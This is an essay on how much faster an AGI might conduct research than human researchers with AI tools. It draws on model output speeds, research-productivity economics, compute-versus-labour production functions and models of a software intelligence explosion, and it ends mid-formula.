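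Paying extra for speed doesn't seem worthwhile for most long jobs. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for programmers recommends the fast setting for live debugging and rapid changes, when a person is waiting for each answer, and the standard setting for long tasks that the model carries out alone.

### Hidden reasoning

Tokens per second also overstates how quickly a useful answer arrives, because many current models write a long chain of reasoning first, often without showing it to the user. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and uses 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning to produce a 500-token answer, the answer takes 110 seconds. That is 4.5 tokens per second, or a little over 3 words per second, compared with 2 words per second for an advanced typist.

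For this reason, Artificial Analysis includes thinking time when it reports how long a model takes to deliver 500 tokens. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)* reports that the model wrote 46.8 tokens per second but took 16.7 seconds to produce its first token. A 500-token reply would therefore take at least 27 seconds, or about 18 tokens per second at most. A fast mode may not shorten the initial wait much, since Anthropic says its own mainly speeds up the writing that follows.

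Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. To complete one set of tests, Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens, GPT-5.1 used 81 million and Gemini 3 Pro used 92 million, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Gemini 3 Pro would have had to generate tokens almost twice as fast as Opus 4.5 to finish in the same time.

The extra tokens are often worthwhile in harder subjects such as mathematics, where models that reason at length do much better. For translation, however, *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning tokens raised the cost while the quality score fell by slightly more than one percentage point. An AGI that had to reason at great length to match a good scientist would lose much of its advantage in raw speed.

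### From writing speed to research speed

English text has roughly three words for every four tokens. At 54 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 40 words per second, or 20 times as many as an advanced typist. At 750 tokens per second, it writes about 560 words per second, or 280 times as many as the typist. Erdil had made a similar conversion with more cautious assumptions and got a factor of about 20 at 50 tokens per second. One of his critics counted lines of code instead and got 18,000 per hour, easily 100 times what a programmer writes, but added that most of what models could then write that fast was boilerplate.

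How many times faster an AI system is than a human depends heavily on the human's task. At its standard speed, GPT-5.6 Sol could write 1,000 words in 25 seconds, more than 1,100 times faster than a researcher who takes an eight-hour day to write the same amount. The comparison is fair only if the model's text is as good as the researcher's, including any discoveries she made while writing.

Reading speed is a more useful comparison, because a person who works with an AI tool has to take in what it produces. Adults read about 4 words per second, so a model at standard speed writes 10 times faster than its user can read, and one at 750 tokens per second writes 140 times faster. The user would need more than three working weeks to read an hour of the faster model's output. Most of that output would be reasoning and drafts the user didn't need to see, but someone or something would still have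 to pick out the parts that matter.

Research takes an AI system much longer than its writing speed suggests, because the system also has to wait for tools and repeat failed work. Suppose a data analysis takes a person eight hours. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, writes 300,000 tokens in each attempt, most of them reasoning and discarded code. At 54 tokens per second, about 20 times a typist's speed, the writing takes 93 minutes. Running its programs and tests takes another hour. If half of all attempts fail, and the agent can tell which, it needs two attempts on average and finishes in about 5.1 hours, only 1.6 times as fast as the person. At 750 tokens per second, about 280 times a typist's speed, the writing takes less than 7 minutes per attempt, but testing still takes an hour. The agent then finishes in 2.2 hours, 3.6 times as fast as the person.

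These numbers are invented, but Cerebras has measured the same effect. In Ultrafast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol could write tokens up to 14 times faster than in standard mode, but it finished a sample of professional tasks from law, finance and engineering only 5.6 times faster, and questions from a very hard academic exam 6.9 times faster. If it wrote 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that writing tokens took up about 88 per cent of the original time on the professional tasks. The other 12 per cent would keep the overall speed-up below 9 times, however fast the chips became. Cerebras sells these chips and ran the tests on tasks the model could already do, so the results are probably favourable. Tasks that involve long calculations or laboratory work would gain less.

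Some experiments get faster when models run faster. OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but that Ultrafast is beginning to let them fit several rounds into a working day. The faster chips therefore also sped up human researchers using an AI tool.

### Estimates of an AGI's serial advantage

No one has measured the serial speed of an AGI, because there is no agreed example of one. Published estimates differ greatly, partly because some describe what physics allows and others describe what today's methods would deliver.

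Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of 10,000 times human speed and the chip engineer's estimate of a million times concern what is physically possible, assuming purpose-built hardware and an algorithm that suits it. Several commenters on Erdil's post gave 10 to 100 times instead. One thought an AI system founding a company would look up tax law, draft a job advertisement and redesign the product 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder, except where it had to wait for other people. He was fairly confident but couldn't prove it, and thought such a system might be decades away. Another commenter based the same range on language models, which were already that much faster than people at tasks both could do.

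A commenter in a forum debate about how quickly AI could multiply the number of researchers gave a higher estimate of 50 to 1,000 times human speed, most likely 100 to 500. He listed speed as an advantage that people could never remove, but didn't show how he got the numbers. His estimate fits the writing speeds of current models on fast chips better than it fits any speed yet measured on whole tasks.

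All of these estimates could be too high if an AGI has to search through many possibilities to do good research. Chess programs once had this limitation. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue could match the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Erdil pointed out that a program on an ordinary computer needed far more time than a top player to play at that level. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, because human players also improved when they had longer to think. Chess programs later became better and faster than people, and AGI might likewise be slow at first and speed up within a few years.

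The differences between the higher estimates matter less for projects with unavoidable waits. In the earlier example of a 100-day project with 10 days of waiting, an AGI running at 1,000 times human speed would finish less than two days sooner than one running at 50 times human speed.

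## How fast human research progresses

The speed advantage an AGI could have over researchers with AI tools depends on how much research time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting. Those shares are hard to measure for research as a whole. Economists have instead measured how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, and histories of individual projects show where the time went.

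### More researchers for the same rate of progress

Research productivity is the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort spent on it:

research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated research productivity for a range of industries, products and firms. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A laboratory that buys an expensive microscope therefore counts as having more researchers, even if it hires nobody.

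The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but sustaining it eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of more than 18, halving roughly every ten years.

Crops followed a similar pattern, with yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat growing at fairly steady rates while the research effort behind them grew several times over. For medicine, the economists counted newly approved drugs and the years of life saved as fewer people died of cancer or heart disease. Drug research became less productive over the whole period, while cancer research became more productive until the 1980s and then less so. Clancy reviewed these results and related papers in *Innovation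 gets (mostly) harder* and also found that technological improvement takes more and more effort in many fields.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could accelerate technology, the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology across the whole economy advanced at a roughly constant rate.

Part of the decline in research productivity comes from measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and means adding tens of billions today. By the number of transistors added, chip researchers have become vastly more productive. Percentages make sense for economists, who want to explain a growth rate, but the choice of unit greatly affects how bleak the record looks.

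The draft essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that growth need not end just because ideas get harder to find. In the usual models, progress continues as long as research effort keeps growing. Adding people may not be enough to sustain that, because the number of researchers has grown by about 4 per cent a year, while the world's population now grows by only about 1 per cent. Tools that made each researcher more productive could make up the shortfall.

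### Longer training

Ideas may also be getting harder to find because people have more to learn before they can look for them. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom) calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), he studied 2.9 million US patents and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors from a public website of birth dates. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. The inventors whose ages he found weren't a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialisation also held within that group.

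Jones was surprised to find that inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge did not start later than inventors in other fields, but worked in larger teams and specialised more narrowly. He reasoned that few people would enter a field that required ten more years of study for the same income, so inventors in difficult fields learn a smaller part of the subject and rely on colleagues for the rest.

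Jones (2010) studied Nobel Prize winners and great inventors in *Age and Great Invention*. The mean age at which they produced their noted work rose by six years over the 20th century, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011). They came to produce less when young and did not make up for it after early middle age.

These findings support the premise that people absorb knowledge slowly, but the lost years are too few to explain the fall in research productivity. 0.66 years is about 2 per cent of a 35-year career, whereas chip research lost about half its productivity every decade. Narrow expertise may slow research more, since a specialist needs other people for every question outside her field. AI tools can help by answering such questions in minutes, though she may not know enough to notice a wrong answer.

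### How fast AI algorithms improve

People improve some technologies much faster than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts the usual estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold each year. A training run that needed 900 chips for a month would need 300 a year later and 100 the year after that. Transistor counts, by comparison, double every two years, which is only a 1.4-fold improvement per year.

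Estimates for AI vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only the main stage of training. Anthropic informally estimated that techniques applied afterwards, such as better prompting and the use of tools, added another factor of three, which would make the total ninefold. Comparing particular models gives a lower estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gain in training efficiency between GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart, at 5-fold to 50-fold, or 1.5-fold to 2.7-fold a year. This estimate is lower partly because GPT-3, which came between them, apparently introduced no major new algorithms.

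Prices fell even faster. In late 2022, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, the same number from a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop, or around tenfold a year. But cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices, and a developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. Model size matters too, because some methods save far more computation in a large model than in a small one.

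All these estimates use data from early 2025 or before, when people still did most of the research. They suggest that people thinking at ordinary speed can make very rapid progress in a field where they can try a new idea within days. However, the researchers' computing power was also growing quickly, so not all of the progress came from their thinking.

### Where the time goes

Researchers spend time on a project thinking, doing the work, waiting for results and waiting for other people. A faster mind shortens the thinking and any work that consists of thinking and typing, such as writing code, but it doesn't make a cell divide sooner or a chip calculate faster. The wait for other people gets shorter only if fast machines take over their part or if those people agree to skip it.

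The first Covid-19 vaccines illustrate all four. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, relying on years of earlier research. The first US authorisation, for the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, came 11 months after the genome was published, and designing the molecule took almost none of that time.

Most of that time went on manufacturing and testing. Pfizer began its final trial in late July and reported full results in mid-November. More than 43,000 people took part, and the company had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. The final analysis used 170 cases. Twice as many volunteers would have produced those cases sooner, so more money and more clinics could have shortened part of the wait. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wanted at least half the participants followed for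 two months after their last dose, and adding volunteers would not have shortened that period.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Pfizer then waited almost a month after announcing its results for the FDA's advisers to meet, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such a meeting. The same rule would have applied to an AGI, and the government could have waived it for either.

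In machine learning, the delays are shorter. Researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish, and then months for a decision on the paper. For NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, authors submitted papers in May and received decisions in September. Most of them could post the paper online in the meantime and start on the next one, so review delayed recognition more than research. Faster thinking would speed up this research more than a vaccine trial, because much of the work besides waiting is reading, coding and deciding what to try.

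### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would hold back a fast mind. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on their book's website, they write that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They expect the limit to be much weaker than it looks, however, because a good thinker can find ways around it:

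- search old data for the answer, and skip the test;
- replace a slow test with a quicker one that is just as reliable;
- run many rough tests in parallel, or one complicated test that answers several questions;
- build equipment that makes experiments faster;
- design something that works whichever theory is right.

People already trade off thinking against testing. Software engineers try things constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails, while people who build a space probe think for years and fit in as many experiments as they can. A mind that could think with very little time or effort would presumably think more and test less in every field.

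The protein-folding program AlphaFold is a good example of the first tactic. Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and it has since predicted more than 200 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that laboratory methods would have taken millions of researcher-years to match these predictions in some respects, though chemists still need experiments for details that matter in drug design. Human researchers use AlphaFold too, so it saves them the same experiments.

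Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that intelligent people keep finding and removing bottlenecks. The project was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Its fastest stretch came before June 2000, when it announced a draft covering about 90 per cent of the genome, nearly three years before the end. Yudkowsky and Soares instead say that improved methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in the last two years.

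The case supports them in that faster sequencing machines did transform the work. But the project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, a speed-up of only 1.15 times, perhaps because the planners had expected better machines. An AGI could have designed those machines sooner, but someone would still have had to build, test and run them. The project also left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mainly repetitive stretches that its machines couldn't piece together. More analysis of the old data could not have filled these gaps. Researchers filled them only in 2022, with new instruments that read much longer pieces of DNA.

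General relativity is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. They write that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, the photographs of the 1919 solar eclipse, but that the delay blocked no real progress. They say careful thinkers could already see that the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

In 1911 Einstein first predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, but his figure was only half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915 when he completed general relativity, before anyone had managed to measure the bending, so he fixed this error by thinking, without an experiment. He had started on the problem in 1907, and a mind a hundred times faster might have needed a month instead of eight years. But the evidence from Mercury's orbit had taken far longer to collect. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported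 the oddity in the orbit in 1859 using observations that went back to 1697, so even a much faster thinker in 1700 would not have had that evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a capable civilisation could have tested general relativity in less than a day with clocks on satellites. That is true if the civilisation already has satellites, but there were none in Einstein's time, and building a space programme would have taken longer than waiting for an eclipse to test the theory.

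Long-term drug safety is a much harder case for their argument. American doctors gave many pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriage from the 1940s until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who had fallen ill in their teens and early twenties. A trial with ten times as many mothers would have revealed more cases but no earlier ones. Tests on short-lived animals could have given a quicker warning, but researchers have to know which animal results carry over to people, and much of that knowledge comes from following people for a long time.

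Even so, better reasoning would have prevented most of the harm. A 1953 trial had already found that DES did not prevent miscarriages, so doctors needed no further experiment to stop prescribing it, yet they continued for 18 more years. Showing that a useful new drug is safe over 20 years would still take close to 20 years, unless researchers understood the body well enough to trust a simulation, and gaining that understanding would require experiments.

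### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how much extra research effort would produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. It uses a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 0.75, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β, which is 2.4, makes progress harder as technology advances.

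1. On the ordinary path, research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, and technology grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.
2. Raising that rate tenfold at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much effort.
3. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year to hold the new pace. Over ten years it grows about 29-fold.
4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620.

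The paper rounds this up to about 1,000. It then multiplies by ten to get 10,000, because thinking cannot fully replace laboratories and physical work. Its notes include a variant in which thinking makes up 70 per cent of research effort and the physical part doesn't grow. The same steps then give about 7,400.

The paper predicts that AI will easily exceed these figures. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort first matches humanity's combined effort and then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. This assumes that AI systems can substitute for human researchers, that computing power and algorithms keep improving, and that nobody agrees to slow down. On that basis, the paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, perhaps after a delay of a few years.

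A note credited to Phil Trammell shows how much estimates of faster progress depend on the equation relating research effort to progress. Suppose researchers do the easily divided work first, leaving mostly experiments that must be done one after another. Progress might then speed up by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effort. Ten million times the effort would make progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The note acknowledges that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

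The estimate also concerns average progress across all of technology. Advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still, so the average should not much reassure someone who wants AGI mainly for cures.

People would find such a pace very hard to match. The world has roughly ten million researchers, so 1,000 times their effort would take ten billion researchers, which is more people than are alive. If that number stayed the same, tools would have to make each researcher about 1,000 times as productive. But the paper compares AI with research in 2025, and people with much better tools would start from a higher level.

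### More people and faster people

All of this evidence comes from adding researchers. Making researchers faster differs from adding more of them in some ways that raise the estimate and others that lower it. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers achieve about as much in a year as the original group would if it worked 30 times faster. Making researchers a hundred times faster should therefore achieve more than having a hundred times as many, at least where research consists of thought. Up to half of the apparent waste from adding researchers may also arise because the ablest people become researchers first, so later recruits are less able on average, whereas copies of one AI system would all be equally able.

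Hiring a researcher usually means paying for a salary, lab space and equipment, and Bloom and colleagues count all that spending as research effort. When research effort on chips grew 18-fold, there were more factories and test machines as well as more engineers. An engineer who thought 18 times faster would still have the same machines to test her designs on. The historical record therefore probably overstates what faster thinking alone would add in chip-making or chemistry, and understates it in mathematics.

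The historical record also covers a period of slow change, in which research effort grew by about 4 per cent a year. Economists simply assumed that λ was 0.75, then estimated β from that growth. Using the same values for a decade in which effort grows fivefold each year means assuming that research would respond in the same way to an increase no field has experienced.

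## Models of research with faster researchers

Economists usually describe research with a production function, a formula for how much research a given mix of inputs yields. In AI research, the inputs are cognitive labour, the thinking done by people and AI systems, and experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas. An AGI would supply a great deal of cognitive labour, but models give different estimates of how much that would help with the same stock of chips.

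### Labour and experiment compute

The usual formula for research effort F is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, compute limits output however much labour is added. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and output has no limit, but adding labour alone gives steadily smaller returns.

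Suppose that a company's compute stays at 1, that both inputs have equal weight, and that its researchers supply 1 unit of labour without AI. Tools make them 5 times as productive, while an AGI workforce would supply 50 units. The AGI's research effort is then

- (0.5 + 0.5 × √50)² ≈ 16.3 under easy substitution, with σ = 2;
- 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/50) ≈ 1.96 under poor substitution, with σ = 0.5.

| Elasticity σ | People with tools | AGI | AGI's lead | Ceiling |
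|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 16.3 | 6.2-fold | none |
| 1 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 3.2-fold | none |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.96 | 1.2-fold | 2 |

In every row, the AGI supplies ten times as much labour as people with tools. When substitution is poor, the extra labour makes little difference because the tools have already brought people close to the ceiling.

The formula has no separate term for serial speed. F is the same whether 50 units of labour come from 50 copies working in parallel or from one mind running 50 times as fast.

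### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They reasoned that a company tries to buy its research as cheaply as possible, so when wages rise relative to the price of compute, it should use more compute per employee. How much more depends on σ:

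ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of employees, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that when wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies use about 28 per cent more compute per employee. If that is right, labour and compute are very good substitutes.

But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models a company is trying to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. Compute had become much cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula does not allow negative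 values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second version's estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

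The two results have very different implications for a software intelligence explosion, meaning a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software on a fixed stock of computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

The exponent φ measures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for duplicated work, and θ is a constant. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1. Progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

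Labour in this model is the number of employees plus the number of AI copies. How fast each of them thinks doesn't appear.

### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Estimates of σ for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a shortage of compute could soon stop a software intelligence explosion. With equal weights, that value would limit AI progress to about 6 times its present speed, however many AGIs worked on it.

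Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, replied that substitution is probably easier in AI research. He thought a ceiling below 10 times the present speed was implausible and one below 30 times was doubtful, so he expected σ to lie between about 0.83 and 1. His main reasons were:

- AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and choose better ones. A washing-machine factory has far less scope for such savings.
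- More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments.
- Companies can reorganise their work around plentiful labour. This takes a factory years, but fast AI systems might do it in days or weeks.
- Some ways of improving AI may need few large experiments, and only one has to succeed.

Davidson also pointed out that the economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. In those data, the number of workers grew, but the workers did not become smarter or faster. The estimates therefore provide little evidence about a workforce that thinks 50 times as fast, which is the case the speed argument depends on.

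With 1,000 times the labour and equal weights, the formula gives a speed-up of about 10 if σ is 0.83 and 32 if σ is 1, the two ends of Davidson's preferred range. He thought the choice between these values of σ hardly mattered in the early stages. He estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI companies would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

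A commenter on his post thought the formula must be wrong if substitution is poor. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million, while labour had grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. The commenter argued that if either input could seriously hold back the other, labour should have held back compute by now. Davidson found this convincing for raw compute, but less so for near-frontier experiments, because companies could probably run no more of those than a decade earlier. He noted, however, that AI progress had not slowed as these experiments became scarcer, which is evidence that they matter less than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies.

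People who do the research are unsure too. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each of them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In this scenario, cognitive labour would rise 900-fold while compute kept growing at its usual rate.

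The answers suggested AI progress would be roughly 2 to 20 times faster. The most cautious researcher expected three years of ordinary progress to take two, and 30 years to take ten. The most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three. Another researcher expected a tenfold speed-up for the next three years' worth of progress, but only about threefold for ten years' worth.

Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments already had to wait for chips, so extra thinking would not help enormously. Others expected the copies to get far more out of each experiment. One estimated that avoiding all bugs, including experiments designed to answer the wrong question, would make experimental work 2 to 5 times faster, while another put the gain at 5 per cent. Small experiments would benefit most, because writing the code takes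 much of the time. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher noted that training with human feedback works on GPT-3 but might have done nothing for GPT-2.

With equal weights in the production function, speed-ups of 2 and 20 from 900 times the labour correspond to elasticities of about 0.5 and 0.93. Both are below 1, so even the optimists expected compute to limit how much the copies could speed up research. But Forethought found the five respondents through existing professional contacts and considered them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also made the workforce both larger and faster, so the answers don't show the effect of either change alone.

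### How far can researchers divide the work?

One of the five worried that work might be hard to divide among so many copies, and that the copies would create more work for one another. Most growth models allow for some of this by making each extra researcher less useful than the last, but they still assume that progress could be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers and equipment. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this assumption is implausible.

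Trammell's example is a robot factory whose engineers are trying to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could make good use of more engineers. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

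Suppose an AI company runs 10,000 AI researchers and has just enough useful work for them. Each year, the number of copies grows tenfold, but better coordination only doubles the number the company can use. After three years, the company has 10 million copies and useful work for only 80,000 of them.

Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI systems do all the research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the conventional models are right and progress can explode.
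- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, progress explodes later and less abruptly.
- If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster but does not keep accelerating.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit on the number of useful researchers rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

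Serial time matters in his argument because experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. But he treats automation mainly as an increase in the number of researchers, and he doesn't list faster thinking by each researcher among its other effects.

### More researchers or faster ones

A project might need ten rounds of work, each with a day of thinking followed by a day-long training run whose result is needed to choose what to try next. One researcher would need 20 days. Fifty researchers could shorten the thinking only by splitting each day's problem into parts, and they would then have to explain their parts to one another. A single researcher who thought 50 times as fast would finish in 10.2 days without dividing the work, and so would avoid the difficulties that concern Trammell.

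But the training runs still take ten days in total, because each step of a run depends on the one before. A company with spare chips could avoid some of the waiting by running every likely follow-up in advance, though the number of runs would grow quickly. With five plausible choices after each result, covering the next three rounds would take 155 runs.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies similar reasoning to people who work with AI agents. A task consists of E decisions, and the agents cannot predict what the person wants for a share ν of them. The person's effort is

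H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The other three terms are the effort per decision of checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. Doubling the size of the task always doubles the person's effort. In simulations with 30 per cent of decisions novel, switching to a much better agent reduced the effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but effort still grew in proportion to the task. Liang admits that this proportional growth follows almost directly from assuming a constant share of novel decisions. If the agent learned the person's wishes during the task, effort might not grow in proportion.

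Teams of people also lose time fitting together everything their agents produce. In Liang's illustrative figures, strong agents cut the human work per decision by 90%, but the shortest possible time for the project falls only from 100 units to 55. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18. AI researchers would lose less time this way if they could read one another's work faster than people can.

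Liang then considers science as a whole. If 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and 10 per cent is a chain of insights, each building on the last, AI tools can speed up science at most tenfold. More agents would not shorten the chain, but a system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in a few days. Liang's equations do not include thinking speed, but the discussion supports the speed argument wherever the chain consists of thought alone. If each insight has to wait for an experiment, the chain also includes that waiting time, which faster thinking would not shorten.

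*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, makes serial speed explicit in a thought experiment. It compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to think and work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
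| Their ability | no better than today's median | a normal mixture | all world-class |

Greenblatt compares three hypothetical companies. SlowCorp has fewer, slower and weaker AI researchers than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has more and better ones, who run at 50 times human speed. He guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in at most about a tenth of the time. If SlowCorp's disadvantages would slow progress that much, AutomatedCorp's advantages should speed it up by about as much. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and most likely about 20 times.

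Greenblatt's guess already allows for large losses. He assumes that multiplying the workforce by 50 raises effective labour only about 3.2-fold, because people get in one another's way. With a 50-fold gain in speed, that makes 160 times the labour, before counting the researchers' greater ability, yet he expects only 20 times the progress. The speed gain includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, which leaves about 17 for faster thinking and easier coordination.

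There are good reasons to doubt the symmetry. People need time to start a project, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. Existing companies have also matched their staff to their compute, as a farmer matches water to land. With a hundredth of the water, the farm would produce far less wheat, but with a hundred times as much it would produce little more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this balance is special, because compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making researchers useless. But Davidson observed that the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown in the same way, so their reply is weaker if research depends on those experiments.

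They also tell readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from 50 years of computing time. A two-month training run would still take two calendar months, during which AutomatedCorp's researchers would experience more than eight years. They could analyse old results or plan many later experiments in that time, but they could not learn the outcome of the run any sooner. The thought experiment does not measure any of this, and it is most useful for checking whether someone's guesses are consistent. For example, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can consistently expect little from AutomatedCorp.

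### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve the algorithms again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, works through simple models of how AI could speed up AI research in this way. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Whitfill explain that AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and they want to know whether to expect an acceleration.

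Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that AI progress already feeds back into AI research to some extent, since AI companies report that their models speed up their own research. Whether this feedback can sustain itself is still an open question. By his account, Cunningham and colleagues focus on directly measuring how strongly AI progress responds to its inputs, and he mentions no term for thinking speed in their framework. His own model derives those responses from the tasks that make up research, which requires more assumptions but makes better use of historical data.

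Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, with less for each. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

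The model also gives a limit for people who work alongside unlimited AI labour:

maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

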